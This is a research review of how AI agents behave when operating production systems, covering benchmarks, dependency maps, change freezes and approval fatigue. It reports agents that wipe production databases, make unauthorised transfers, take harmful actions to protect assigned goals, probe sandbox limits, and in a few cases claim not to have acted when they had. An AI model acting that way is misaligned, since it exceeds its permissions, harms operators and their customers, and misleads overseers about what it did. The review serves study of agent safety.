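Models do sometimes respond to danger, particularly when it makes the requested action wrong. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contains 263 pairs of tasks for agents in simulated workplaces. In each pair, one task was fine to carry out, and the other had a single change that meant the agent should refuse or ask. An agent that always acted or always refused would fail one task in every pair.

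In one category, the change made the request itself too risky to carry out without checking, while in another the risk emerged only while the agent was working. The table shows how often some of the 17 models correctly held back, counting only pairs in which the model completed the harmless version.

| Model | High stakes visible at the start | Risk discovered during the work |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 77.5% | 88.1% |
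| GPT-5 | 74.4% | 70.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 70.0% | 76.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 60.1% | 89.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 51.0% | 71.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 10.0% | 61.9% |

Each category had only 30 to 39 pairs, and each model attempted each task once, so the individual figures are rough. Still, Haiku held back in about 70% of the high-stakes cases in AgentAbstain, even though it barely reacted to blast radius in UnderspecBench. The most likely explanation is that the added danger in AgentAbstain changed the right answer from acting to not acting, whereas in UnderspecBench it made an error more harmful but left the requested action correct. A model may recognise that it shouldn't take a dangerous action but still not check its target any more carefully before taking a permitted one.

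Liu and colleagues also found that models refused or asked about as often in tasks that involved changes (63.0%) as in tasks that only involved reading (62.0%). Seven of the 17 models refused less often when changes were involved. An agent that treats a restart much like a status query needs a more specific reason to stop than the fact that the command changes something.

In AgentAbstain, models on average got both halves right in 46% of pairs about disproportionate consequences, but in only 40% of pairs where information was missing, ambiguous or conflicting. This is compatible with UnderspecBench, where identifying facts mattered more than severity signals, because AgentAbstain tested whether agents notice that an identifying fact is missing. UnderspecBench showed that agents often guess when it is, so supplying the exact name of the database can help a lot even though agents are bad at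 realising that they need it.

### When a sale makes both choices worse

A severity signal can also make doing nothing seem worse. *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (Jaipersaud and Creager, 2026) studied this trade-off in one older open model, Qwen2.5-32B, using 252 dilemmas. Each dilemma paired one of 14 goals with one of 18 harms, and the model had to either cause the harm or give up the goal.

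They first had the model compare the goals with each other and the harms with each other, which gave every goal an importance score *G* and every harm a severity score *H*. They then predicted the model's choice in each dilemma using

d = α + β₁G − β₂H,

where *d* is the log-odds that the model chooses the harmful action and the β weights are positive. This simple sum explained about 56% of the variation in dilemmas that the researchers had held back from the fitting. Severity alone explained about 30%, and importance alone about 23%. The model therefore did respond to severity, but a more important goal could cancel the response.

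At the shop, telling the agent "it is the weekend of a sale" raises both scores, because a restart would stop more purchases and slow payments are losing the shop more sales. Suppose, with invented numbers, that *d* is −1 on an ordinary day, which gives a 27% chance of a restart. If the sale only made the restart look worse and lowered *d* by 2, the chance would fall to about 5%. If it also made the repair seem more urgent by the same amount, *d* would stay at −1 and the chance at 27%. This might be one reason general warnings have so little effect on agents that have a job to finish. The dilemmas involved matters such as injury and deception, though, so the idea needs testing on infrastructure.

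The model also chose the harmful action more often when it had to issue a tool call (73.8% of the time) than when it described its next step in a sentence (47.8%) in the same scenario. Infrastructure agents always act through tool calls, so a model that sounds careful when an engineer questions it in chat may be less careful when it acts on real systems.

Jaipersaud and Creager also placed the dilemmas in a simulated mailbox. The harmful-action rate was 45.3% when the prompt stated the conflict openly and 2.8% when the model had to find the facts itself. But in 84% of the mailbox runs, the model never reached a decision either way. A low rate of harmful actions can therefore mean that an agent didn't get far enough to do harm, rather than that it acted carefully.

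Telling a model how bad an error would be may work better than a general warning. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) tested when models make a prediction themselves and when they pass the case to a person. Models came close to the best possible decisions when they were told how bad an error would be and had extra time to reason. Without that help, the point at which they escalated varied unpredictably, with a difference of 25 percentage points between two sizes of the same model, Qwen3.5. The tests covered only predictions with two possible answers, which are much simpler than choosing a repair.

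The shop could tell its agent how much time each mistake loses in the same way. In the earlier example, a needless restart loses six minutes, and waiting when the database has locked up loses 15. With those figures, the agent should restart without waiting only if the chance of a lock-up is above about 29%. On Saturday afternoon, payments are slow but still going through, so that chance is close to zero. Stating both figures gives the agent a reason to check whether any payments are succeeding, which "be careful, this is production" does not.

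### Better context and fewer critical failures

A second experiment from July 2026 found a large benefit from better context, though it didn't test infrastructure agents. In *AI Agents Do Not Fail Alone*, Bousetouane (2026) tested agents for customer support, healthcare claims and legal drafting, running on GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. He varied the quality of each agent's context while keeping its model fixed.

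The poor context had a vague role, weak descriptions of the tools and little reference material. The structured context defined the role clearly, specified the tools' inputs and supplied relevant documents. The hardened context added rules about when to refuse, escalate or ask for confirmation, and separated trusted instructions from text that might contain an attack. Each of the 300 evaluations had 25 turns of conversation under adversarial pressure.

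| Context | Critical failures per evaluation | Safety score out of 10 | Overall score out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | 4.11 | 3.15 | 3.15 |
| Structured | 1.33 | 4.95 | 5.49 |
| Hardened | 1.56 | 4.80 | 5.16 |

With poor context, an agent had a critical failure about once every six turns. Structured context reduced the frequency to about once every 19 turns. Adding rules about danger didn't reduce it further, and the slight rise to 1.56 may be chance, since the paper gives no margin of error. Bousetouane suggests that the extra rules made the agents more conservative, which would explain a lower overall score but not a lower safety score.

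As in UnderspecBench, information about the task helped and extra warnings didn't, but the evidence here is weaker. The structured context changed the role, the tools and the documents at once, so there is no way to tell how much of the gain came from facts. The poor context was also deliberately bad, which leaves less for the hardened version to improve.

The scoring is another reason for doubt. A panel of language models scored both the context and the behaviour, using software from ProofAgent.ai, where Bousetouane works. In a side experiment, an agent wrote a policy runbook with each kind of context. The runbook written with poor context scored 2 out of 10 for avoiding invented facts, but a separate detector found no unsupported claims in it. At least one of those measurements must be unreliable. The drop from 4.11 to 1.33 is probably large enough that some scoring errors wouldn't erase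 it, but it doesn't measure how many database outages a service catalogue would prevent.

More information doesn't always improve an infrastructure agent's answers. *Task-Aware Harness Provisioning for LLM Agents in Mission-Critical Infrastructure Operations* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, August 2026) tested GPT-5.4 on 240 tasks in a simulated data-centre cooling system and a simulated power grid. The agent was tested at five levels of support, starting with the task alone and then adding manuals, live measurements, the system's layout and physical rules, and a simulator. It did best with less than full support in five of the 12 types of cooling task and four of the 12 types of grid task.

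When Lin, Zhang and colleagues chose the level of support by type of task, average accuracy on new cooling tasks rose only from 0.652 to 0.670, which is within the variation between repeated runs. On power grid tasks, accuracy fell from 0.806 to 0.762. These results are a modest reason to leave out irrelevant material and a stronger reason not to remove information from every agent by default. The researchers scored whether answers were correct, so the results don't show whether the agent would have done less damage.

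### Facts that agents read but did not use

Telling an agent which database is production doesn't help if the agent doesn't act on that information. Kaya and colleagues told agents running on four small open models that production was in database 0 and staging in database 1 of Valkey, an in-memory database. But every connection to Valkey starts in database 0. When asked to clean up or reset staging, the agents wiped production data in 42 of 72 trials.

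In most of these cases the agent never switched to database 1. It ran either a command that empties the current database or one that empties every database on the server. The agents had the fact that should have prevented the mistake, but the commands they ran did not include it. Under a restricted account that couldn't run either command, the same tasks destroyed no production data. A tool that required the database name in every command might also have helped, since the name would then be part of the command rather than something to remember.

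Stronger models also ignore what they read. In the AgentAbstain tasks where a problem emerged during the work, 74% of failures came after the agent had seen the problem in a tool's output. Seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 made unauthorised $500 transfers after acknowledging that a required check was unavailable. Liu and colleagues found a few cases in which the agent acted and then claimed not to have, which would be especially confusing during an outage.

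*Read and Ignore* (Kozachek and Srivastava, 2026) tested agents with much vaguer instructions. Ten mostly small or older models were given a folder of public-service records, such as budgets or hospital staffing tables, and prompts such as "Do what you want." Agents read the records in 96.9% of these runs. The records contained unresolved problems, such as overdue reviews and gaps in the data. In runs with nine of the models, agents mentioned at least one such problem 72% of the time but worked on one only 4.3% of the time. But they had no way to contact a user, and in about a third of runs they said they needed an instruction, so some of this inaction was reasonable.

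Giving agents a clear task created a different problem. When the prompt asked for a short summary of the files, agents wrote something in 86.0% of runs but read the records in only 50.0%. An agent with a definite job, such as fixing slow payments, may skip a change calendar it would have read if it had nothing else to do. This is another reason to prefer an automatic summary before each action.

Kozachek and Srivastava found one change that looks like greater care. Agents tested the limits of their environment in 0.34 turns per run when they had records to read, compared with 0.87 in an almost empty folder. Most of this testing involved blocked software imports, and few agents tried to escape. The drop may mean that the agents became more careful, or only that the records gave them something else to do.

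### The missing freeze experiment

A change freeze is partly an identifying fact, because it means a restart needs someone's permission, and partly a severity signal, because it suggests that this is a bad time for an outage. Results on vague warnings about production may therefore underestimate how well agents would obey a freeze. Taukoor and colleagues' controller experiment suggests that a capable model can use a fact that directly changes the right answer, but their machine had no urgent fault for the model to repair.

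Kaya and colleagues included a freeze among their database tasks. The example prompt contains a notice that the freeze lasts until Monday, an order not to change anything, and a question about how many production orders customers have cancelled. Answering only requires reading, so the freeze doesn't conflict with the task. The design also doesn't appear to include the same request without the freeze. The test can therefore reveal agents that make changes for no reason, but not how many changes a freeze prevents.

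No published experiment seems to have added a freeze record or a criticality rank to otherwise identical infrastructure tasks. None of the experiments described here tested GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2, and extrapolating to them is risky. Liu and colleagues found that newer Claude and Gemini models had become better at holding back, by 13 and 22 percentage points, while newer GPT-5 and DeepSeek models had become better at completing tasks and worse at holding back. The overall rate of destructive actions a developer reports for a new model would show how often the model does damage, but not whether a freeze notice changes that.

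The shop could run the missing experiment on a copy of its own system. In every run, the agent would face the same slow payments service and be able to restart the ledger. Half the runs would include a calendar entry for the freeze, and half of each group would include the ledger's criticality rank and its list of callers. A program would check whether the agent restarted the database, asked the duty manager or stopped the heavy query. By a standard rule of thumb, detecting a fall in restarts from 65% to 45% would take about 100 runs in each group, and detecting a fall to 60% would take about 1,500.

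A weak result would be a reason to rely more on gates such as GuardedAct, which act on a damage estimate whether or not the estimate changes the model's behavior. The experiment would also need runs in which the database really has locked up and the duty manager has approved a restart, because otherwise an agent that never restarted anything would get a perfect score.

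## How accurate are dependency maps and service records?

Showing an agent the list of services that call the ledger helps only if the list is right. A gate that looks up the ledger's rank and a program that adds up damage across a dependency graph also need accurate records. Limits on access depend on records least, because an agent without the access to restart the ledger can't restart it even if the catalogue is wrong.

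There seems to be no published figure for the overall accuracy of a company's dependency map, probably because measuring it would require a complete map to compare against. Partial measurements suggest that maps capture frequently used connections well but are much less reliable for rare calls and for infrastructure that many services share. Labels that people maintain by hand are often out of date.

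### Calls that leave no trace

Most companies record only a sample of requests. Huye, Shkuro and Sambasivan (2023), in *Lifting the veil on Meta's microservice architecture*, describe one group of traces for which Meta records 0.01% of requests at random. If a company records a share *p* of requests, a dependency that requests use *n* times appears on the map at least once with probability

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

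In the invented summary for the shop's agent, payments called the ledger 9,000 times in an hour and reports called it 40 times. If those rates were constant and the shop sampled 0.01% of requests, the chance of each arrow appearing would be:

| Period the map covers | Payments → ledger | Reports → ledger |
|---|---|---|
| One hour | 59% | 0.4% |
| One day | almost 100% | 9% |
| One week | almost 100% | 49% |
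| 30 days | almost 100% | 94% |

A map made from one day's traces would usually show payments as the ledger's only caller. A map made from a month's traces would probably include reports, but it would also include services that stopped calling the ledger three weeks ago.

In practice, many services call some other services only rarely. In the three groups of Meta traces that Huye and colleagues studied, 72% to 82% of callers had a usual set of services that they called more than half the time. Their other calls went mainly to services that appeared only occasionally.

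Another sampling method waits until requests finish and keeps traces of the slow or failed ones. *Trace Sampling 2.0* (2025) points out that this discards normal traces. A dependency that has always worked well may therefore be missing from the map, so an agent about to break it would get no warning.

*Mint* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports that one large shopping system at Alibaba produces about 20 million gigabytes of traces a day. Over 30 days, 27% of searches for a particular trace at Alibaba failed because sampling had discarded it. The share of missing dependencies is probably much lower, since thousands of similar requests can reveal the same dependency.

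A service without tracing code produces no spans. In one group of Meta's traces, 80% of the call paths that reached the third level ended there without a proper record, and the researchers couldn't tell what came next. Most traces in that group were too short for this to matter. Some of Meta's traces also begin partway through a request and leave out the services that made the earlier calls. This is a more serious problem for estimating damage, because those services are the callers that a restart would harm.

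Tracing software also loses some records it is supposed to keep. *Characterizing Microservices and Accommodating Tracing Observability Loss* (Huye, 2026) found that 35% of Alibaba's public traces from 2021 and 11% of those from 2022 lacked at least one whole call. In a set of Uber traces, 5.7% had a gap. Some inconsistency appeared in 99.5% and 85.8% of the Alibaba traces, but the most common kind was a missing duplicate record, which doesn't change the dependency map.

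These counts include only gaps that other records reveal. A trace that loses its last call just looks shorter. Every purchase ends with a call to the ledger, so a trace missing that call would look like a complete trace ending at payments.

Software can repair some gaps. Huye's program raised the share of complete traces in the 2021 data from 58% to 84%, using identifiers that encode each call's position in the request. OpenTelemetry, the format in the shop example, has no such identifiers. Guessing the missing calls from similar traces is unreliable, because 40% of callers in the 2021 data varied their calls in ways that the records couldn't explain, and those callers made 60% of all calls. Tracing software is more likely to drop records when it is overloaded, so a map of the last ten minutes, like ARBITER's, may be least complete during an incident.

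### Shared foundations

Some dependencies never appear in a customer's request. Suppose the shop's gateway fetches its settings, including the keys it uses to check logins, from a configuration service once a minute. The configuration service stores those settings on the ledger's database server, because years ago somebody wanted to avoid paying for a second server. A timer starts each fetch, so the fetch isn't part of any purchase, and nobody added the configuration service to the catalogue.

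When the agent restarts the ledger, the gateway can't refresh its settings. Once its copy of them expires, the gateway turns away every visitor, including people who are only browsing. The agent had predicted in its summary that browsing would continue.

The hidden dependency might keep the gateway degraded for as long as checkout is, which would raise the restart's blast radius from 0.595 to 0.895. A gate with a fixed limit of 0.7 would allow the restart if it used the incomplete map but block it if it used the correct one. Missing callers always make an action look safer than it is, so these errors don't average out.

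Thousands of services can depend on a single shared service. At Meta, the service with the most callers was a vault that stores credentials for other services. It had 14,084 callers, about three-quarters of the company's services. Huye and colleagues could count them because they built their graph from logs of communication between all deployed services instead of sampled traces. Most of the vault's callers were parts of large internal platforms, such as the one that runs machine-learning models.

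Name lookup, login, quotas and storage can work in much the same way. The volume deleted at PocketOS held the production database, but it was not a service and received no calls that a request trace would label with its name.

A map can also combine too much into one entry. Some of Meta's databases and platforms appear as a single service, even though they do separate work for many teams. If the shop's map had one entry for "databases", restarting an unused database would appear to risk disrupting every service that uses any database.

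### How quickly the map changes

On one day in December 2022, Meta had 18,500 active services running as more than 12 million copies. Huye and colleagues counted 393,622 connections between services, although their summary gives the figure as "over 180,000". Nobody could draw or check a map of these connections by hand. Meta doesn't centrally coordinate the shape of this network, because each team decides how to build and maintain its own services.

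Over 22 months, Meta's engineers and automated platforms created 180,000 new services, and about 90% of them disappeared in that time. Most of this turnover came from the machine-learning platform, which gives each customer's model its own service name. Among ordinary services, 7.7% lasted less than a week, while 40% existed for the whole 22 months. A catalogue that staff review once a month would miss many short-lived services, but it could still be accurate for a long-lived one such as payments.

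### Who maintains the labels?

Traces can be updated automatically, but people usually have to record who owns a service and how important it is. There is little direct evidence on how accurate those records are.

Uber's experience is probably the best indication of how accurate service records are. When Bansal and colleagues prepared to shut down less critical services during emergencies, teams had to reconsider their services' classifications. They moved about 200 services to a higher class, roughly 5% of the nearly 4,000 in Uber's production tiers. Not all 200 labels were mistakes, because teams could also raise a service's class to deal with a critical service's dependence on it. But before the review, an agent that relied on these classes would have treated the 200 services as less important than they were.

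Two US government audits from 2026 found similar problems in more general inventories. The US Department of Justice (DOJ) Office of the Inspector General (2026) found that inconsistent record-keeping had left the department's list of information systems incomplete and outdated. Most of the errors were minor, but staff had put two systems in the wrong category under a federal security law. The US National Archives (NARA) Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of NARA's Information Technology Inventory* (2026) found thousands of records without a user or location, and equipment still assigned to former employees. An agent that used records like these to find out whom to ask about a database could get the name of a former employee.

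Companies also report inaccuracies in their configuration management databases, which list their IT systems and the relationships between them. According to BetaNews' *Nearly half of enterprises face increased cost*, 56% of companies in a YouGov survey put the accuracy of their database at 85% or less. The figure is only a rough guide because respondents rated their own accuracy and the survey's sponsor, Oomnitza, sells software for managing such records. But even 85% accuracy is not very good when a decision uses several records. If each record had an independent 85% chance of being right, all five records for the shop's services and database would be right only 44% of the time.

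Software can help keep ownership records current. *Ownership at Large* (Ahlgren, Berezin and colleagues, 2020) describes a Facebook system that suggests owners for many millions of files, data tables and configurations. It looks for the person best placed to understand and maintain each one at a given time. The system can find a replacement for an owner who has left, but the person who knows a database best may not have the authority to approve a restart during a freeze.

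### A correct map and the wrong repair

An agent with perfect records can still misdiagnose the problem. Bilal and colleagues list incorrect diagnoses and outdated evidence as separate kinds of failure. If the heavy query from reports is slowing payments, a complete map lets an agent predict exactly whom a ledger restart would harm, but it doesn't show that stopping the query would be enough.

SRE-Marathon, the September 2026 test by Tian and colleagues, shows that agents can be far from a successful repair even when they have a dependency map. The agents worked on sample applications with 11 to 41 services and could request a call graph built from traces. These small, well-instrumented applications should be much easier to map than Meta's systems.

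The best score of 41.3 out of 100 is not the percentage of faults that an agent repaired. The test gives each fault up to three points of equal value:

1. *a* = 1 if the agent connects the fault with one of its alerts.
2. *b* = 1 if the agent names the exact service and component responsible.
3. *c* = 1 if the agent repairs the fault before the test removes it.

A later stage counts only if the agent has passed the earlier ones, so the score is

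100 × average of (a + ab + abc) / 3.

An attempt at a forbidden operation, such as reading protected secrets, would halve the score, but no agent made one.

The winning method combined fixed rules for grouping alerts with a language model, Kimi K2.5. It connected 77.5% of faults to an alert and correctly located 49.1%, but repaired only 1.7%. It completed all three stages for only one fault, which contributed about 0.6 of its 41.3 points. A runbook with no language model came second with 33.5 points.

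Access to the map didn't ensure a correct diagnosis. Seven of the nine methods that used Kimi K2.5 located at most 20% of faults, though the scoring gave no credit for a correct diagnosis in unexpected words. The task was also harder because, depending on the application, 39% to 76% of alerts could have come from more than one active fault.

When the agents did act, they usually chose a service that was faulty but applied a repair that didn't work. One simple agent took 46 actions, 44 of them on faults it never repaired. In another case, Claude Code found the right service, tried two useless configuration changes and a patch that the test's safety rules rejected, and then rolled the service back. The test removed the fault two minutes later, before the rollback could take effect.

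Wrong repairs can also harm customers. One method using Kimi K2.5 left about 50% more requests failing or slow than taking no action did. The same method did slightly better than no action when it used GPT-5.6 Luna.

These repair rates are probably lower than a company would see on an ordinary day, because an average of about six faults were active at once, most lasted between four and twelve minutes, and neither model was among the most capable. In shorter runs with five faults that lasted until the end of the run unless repaired, one agent repaired half of them, compared with 0.6% in the full test. Tian and colleagues also cite another benchmark, with one fault at a time, in which leading agents diagnosed up to 72.6% of problems and fixed up to 78.5%.

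### Comparing sources and dating each fact

A second source can reveal dependencies that the first missed. Uber's live-traffic analysis covers trillions of calls a day and looks for services that return errors whenever a service they call fails. It found 3,041 unsafe dependencies. A separate program that reads source code found another 1,114, some in code that rarely runs and some in unreleased changes.

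The shop could count a service as a caller if it appears in the catalogue, the traces or the source code. It could also check which programs are connected to the ledger at that moment. This check would find the configuration service if it keeps a connection open, but it would miss a payroll job that connects once a month.

Comparing two sources also gives a rough estimate of how many dependencies both miss. Suppose, with invented numbers, that traces show 90 dependencies, the catalogue lists 60, and 54 appear in both. The traces include 54 of the catalogue's 60, or 90%. If they also include 90% of all dependencies, there are about 100 in total. The two sources together contain 96, so about four are missing from both. The true number missing is probably higher, because a timer-driven job that nobody registered is likely to be absent from both sources.

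Mint addresses sampling more directly by keeping an outline of every request and full details of only some. The outlines would make rare calls visible, but only between services that have tracing code. In tests, Mint cut storage to an average of 2.7% of the original, and Alibaba used it in production for more than two months.

The shop should also record when each fact was last confirmed. "Payments calls the ledger, seen two minutes ago" is much stronger evidence than "tier 3, entered by hand in 2023". Different facts need different expiry times, because an incident can change within minutes while a database may stay in the same tier for years. But an old date doesn't prove that a fact is wrong. If the reports service last called the ledger 25 days ago, its owners may have retired that connection, or the service may be due to run again on Friday.

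### Treating unknown as high risk

If a service has no recorded callers, a cautious gate would treat it as if something important depended on it. Bilal and colleagues propose a version of this in which an agent needs stronger evidence as its authority increases. An agent with an incomplete record of the ledger could still read its logs or draft a repair, but would need a person's approval to restart the ledger.

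In the shop, however, the ledger's record lists two callers and has a recent date and no empty fields, so nothing in it would trigger a question from the gate about the configuration service. If most records are poor, the rule could also send nearly every action to a person. The shop would then have a reason to improve its records or switch the rule off.

### Breaking things on purpose

An arrow from A to B on a dependency map shows that A calls B, but not whether A fails when B does. Engineers can find out by blocking the calls, which is called fault injection. Uber gradually blocks more of the traffic to less critical services until they receive none, and checks whether the critical ones keep working. It had run about 43 of these drills in production and more than 70 in staging.

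Uber also tests new releases of critical services on a small part of its live traffic. For five minutes, it blocks their calls to less critical services and automatically rolls back any release that fails without them. This check covered about 8,000 deployments a week and caught three new unsafe dependencies in 45 days. Bansal and colleagues say the number is low because the program that reads source code catches most problems earlier. In separate tests, AI agents used Uber's mobile apps while calls were blocked and found 23 weaknesses that would have affected customers.

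The programme required a central team of about 50 engineers and repairs by teams across the company. It covers only services that don't store data. Uber plans to cover databases such as the ledger later, but these are harder to test because a badly handled interruption can lose transactions.

The shop could start by restarting the ledger in a staging copy, but that would reveal the hidden dependency only if staging also keeps its settings on the ledger's server. A planned restart of the real ledger on a quiet night, with engineers watching, would be a better test, but it could be too short. If the gateway's copy of its settings lasts for an hour, a six-minute restart won't appear to affect browsing, and the dependency will stay hidden until the ledger is down for longer.

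## What do freezes, approvals and delays cost?

A company that can't trust its dependency map can still protect a weekend sale by banning changes until Monday and requiring a person to approve doubtful actions. Supporters say that nobody can reliably predict which change will break something, and that an outage during a sale does more harm than a feature that arrives three days late. Critics answer that blanket restrictions also delay repairs, build up a backlog of changes, and give reviewers so many requests that they stop reading them.

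AI strengthens the arguments both for and against freezes by increasing the number of changes. AI-assisted development has more than doubled the number of changes that Spotify's engineers merge each month, according to InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026). More changes create more chances of an outage, but a freeze of the same length also delays more than twice as many changes.

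### How Meta runs a freeze

*Leveraging Risk Models to Improve Productivity for Effective Code Un-Freeze at Scale* (Mockus, Abreu et al., 2025) gives the most detailed account of how a large company, Meta, runs code freezes. Software companies traditionally froze one copy of their code to stabilise it before a release, while engineers kept working in another. Meta's engineers all work in a single shared copy, so a freeze interrupts everyone and has to be short.

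Meta freezes code during holidays and major events because an outage would affect unusually many users. It also freezes code at weekends, mainly so that any outage happens on a weekday, when engineers are at work. The weekend freezes hold back a smaller share of changes.

The earliest version blocked every change unless the engineer obtained an exception. Engineers objected that this stopped harmless work, such as changes to internal tools. Managers then asked an expert in each area to list the most important parts of the code. In a "red zone", the system blocks changes to those parts. In a "yellow zone", an engineer can go ahead after giving a reason and, in some cases, getting the expert's approval.

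During a three-day freeze at Meta in July 2023, the system stopped 26% of changes. Engineers released 8.8% of all changes by giving a reason from a pre-approved list. They requested individual approval for another 1.0% and got it for 0.28%, or about a quarter of those requests. The remaining 17% or so waited for up to three days.

### The backlog

A freeze mostly moves risk to a later date. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the online shop would normally make 80 changes during a two-week sale, and that each has a 1% chance of causing an outage. The shop should then expect 0.8 outages during the sale. A freeze would delay the changes until afterwards, but the expected number of outages would still be 0.8 unless engineers used the delay to make the changes safer.

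The shop benefits because an outage costs less on an ordinary day. If an outage costs $50,000 during the sale and $10,000 afterwards, the freeze saves 0.8 × $40,000 = $32,000, or $400 for each delayed change. The freeze is worthwhile if delaying a change costs less than $400 on average. A new colour scheme can easily wait, but a fix for a security flaw probably can't.

Releasing all 80 changes on Monday morning would reduce the saving. Some of the changes may work alone but fail together, and if the shop breaks, an engineer has 80 possible causes to check instead of one. Spreading the backlog over several days makes the cause easier to find but lengthens the delay.

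### An outage during the freeze

A freeze is hardest to defend when the shop is already malfunctioning. Suppose slow payments lose the shop a fifth of its purchases, so that five minutes of slowness loses as many as one minute of closure. Restarting the ledger database closes the shop for six minutes and leaves it slow for another 20, which loses as many purchases as ten minutes of closure. Waiting 50 minutes with slow payments for somebody to approve a repair loses the same number.

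Stopping the heavy query from reports would do almost no harm. If the freeze counts that as a change and the duty manager is asleep, the shop has to wait and gets very little protection in return. A freeze therefore needs a precise definition of "change", which is rarely included in a calendar entry.

If the database locks up completely, each minute of waiting costs the shop a full minute of sales. The freeze can't prevent that loss, but it can still protect the data. Even in an emergency, an agent shouldn't be allowed to delete tables or rebuild the database from an old copy, because those actions could permanently destroy data when the shop might otherwise have lost only an afternoon of sales.

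The shop could decide most of this before the sale, as Meta does with its list of accepted reasons. It might let an agent stop a query at any time, but restart the ledger only if no payment has succeeded for two minutes. It would still forbid deletion. The gateway, not the agent, would have to check the payment count.

DORA's *Streamlining change approval*, guidance from a Google research programme on software delivery, recommends making the normal approval process fast and reliable enough to use in emergencies too. Staff then wouldn't have to learn a rarely used procedure during an outage.

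### Meta's Diff Risk Score

If a small share of changes causes most outages, a freeze only needs to stop those changes. Meta scores the risk of code changes with a model called the Diff Risk Score. It was developed from simpler models that Mockus and colleagues trained on Meta's incident records, which identify the change that triggered each outage.

Their models used logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum of features into a probability:

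P(outage) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …)).

The file model's features *x* include whether a file was part of an earlier change that caused an outage, whether it belongs to a core service, how long it is and how much of it the tests cover. A change gets the score of its riskiest file. The change model scores the whole change and adds features such as the number of files and lines altered and the author's experience with that code. Planners choose what share of changes to hold, and the system sets the threshold from the scores of recent changes.

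The researchers replayed past changes to compare the models with the experts' lists, holding the same share of changes each time. The first row below shows the result expected by chance.

| How to choose which changes to hold | Changes held | Outage-causing changes caught |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 27.3% | 27.3% |
| Experts' lists | 27.3% | 38% |
| File model | 27.3% | 56.0% |
| Change model | 27.3% | 60.8% |

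The experts did only modestly better than chance. The change model did much better, though it missed almost four in ten. If it worked equally well at the shop, it would hold about 22 of the 80 changes, saving about $890 per delay. Delaying the other 58 would save only about $220 each. If the average delay costs $300, the shop should hold the 22 and release the rest.

Meta used the change model in its winter 2023 freeze. The system held 16% of changes, and engineers released 5.7% after giving a reason. Compared with the previous winter, 42% more changes went through and outages fell by 52%, so outages per change fell by about two-thirds. This is encouraging, but it compares just two winters, and Meta may have improved its testing or systems in between. The comparison also leaves out any outages that held changes caused after the freeze.

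Changes with more reviewers and better-tested files had higher predicted risk, probably because engineers take more care with code they already consider dangerous. Meta looked for other features that engineers could sensibly act on. Otherwise, an agent told to lower its risk score could do so by asking for fewer reviews.

Language models didn't immediately improve on this. *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk* (2024) reports that StarBERT, an early model, caught 15% to 39% fewer outage-causing changes than logistic regression. The current risk score, which Meta used to let changes through during the 2024 partner event, comes from a fine-tuned version of Llama, Meta's language model. Meta now counts 19 uses for its risk tools.

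These results come mostly from human-written code changes that colleagues reviewed and automated tests checked before release, and none come from agents operating live systems. Restarting the ledger changes no code, so most of the features would have no value. Agents appear only in Meta's plans to have them write changes that reduce risk. The yellow zone also relies on engineers to give honest reasons for an exception. Having to write a reason may discourage careless requests from engineers, but a language model can easily write a plausible reason for any action.

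### Surveys of formal approval

Many organisations send important changes to a change advisory board, a committee outside the team proposing the change. DORA's *Accelerate* (2019) surveyed software professionals about this practice. Respondents whose organisations required approval from a board or senior manager were 2.6 times more likely to be low performers. DORA found no evidence that formal approval was associated with a lower rate of failed changes. It did find support for the idea that extra approvals lead to larger, less frequent releases, with more failures.

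The figure of 2.6 overstates the case against approval. DORA's measure of performance includes speed, and waiting for a committee slows a team almost by definition. DORA also notes that organisations tend to add approvals after things go wrong, so unreliable software may lead to heavy approval as well as result from it. The lack of any link between approval and fewer failures is stronger evidence against approval boards, because they exist to prevent failures. But a survey can't show how the same teams would have done without a board.

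Other evidence suggests that boards rarely reject changes. High Scalability's *The Swedbank Outage shows that Change Controls don't work* (2023) summarises a review by Britain's financial regulator of about a million production changes. Boards approved more than 90% of major changes, and at some firms they rejected none in 2019. Boards with high approval rates may still be useful, since teams may fix or drop weak proposals before the meeting.

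Some surveys also support selective change management. Forrester's *The New Change Management* found a strong correlation between effective change management and better availability, but found no benefit from sending every change to a board. DORA recommends review by a colleague for ordinary changes and extra scrutiny for risky ones.

DORA's latest annual survey, *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025), had nearly 5,000 respondents. AI use was associated with faster delivery but less stable releases. DORA sorted respondents into seven groups. The 17% in the group it calls "constrained by process" reported stable systems, but also a lot of burnout and little valuable output. The slow process might keep those systems stable. However, 40% of respondents were in two groups whose teams were both fast and stable, so heavy process doesn't seem to be necessary for stability.

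### People who approve nearly everything

An agent that asks permission for each command requires people to make many more decisions than a weekly board does. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users approved 93% of Claude Code's prompts and paid less attention as the prompts accumulated. By August 2026 the approval rate was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most prompts probably concern safe commands, so approving nearly all of them could be correct.

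In a controlled study, a research firm had 1,053 paid testers do coding work with the agent, and at one point replaced the text of a permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers were working in a test environment on projects that weren't their own, so a manager responsible for the ledger would probably be more careful, but could still get tired.

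Anthropic's response was auto mode, in which a second language model reviews commands in place of the user. Actions that only read, and edits inside the project folder, skip the review. A quick filter flags any other action that might be dangerous, and the model then reasons about the flagged actions. If it blocks three in a row, or 20 in a session, the agent has to ask a person.

Anthropic measured the error rates of its original version on real commands from its own staff. The quick filter alone blocked 8.5% of ordinary actions, and the full process blocked 0.4%, or one in 250. But the full process also missed more danger. Out of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted, it missed 17%, compared with 6.6% for the filter alone. With so few cases, the full process's true miss rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

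In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewing model detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, when a user said "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), the model treated this as consent to overwrite the project's history, without checking whether consent to the task covered the action's blast radius.

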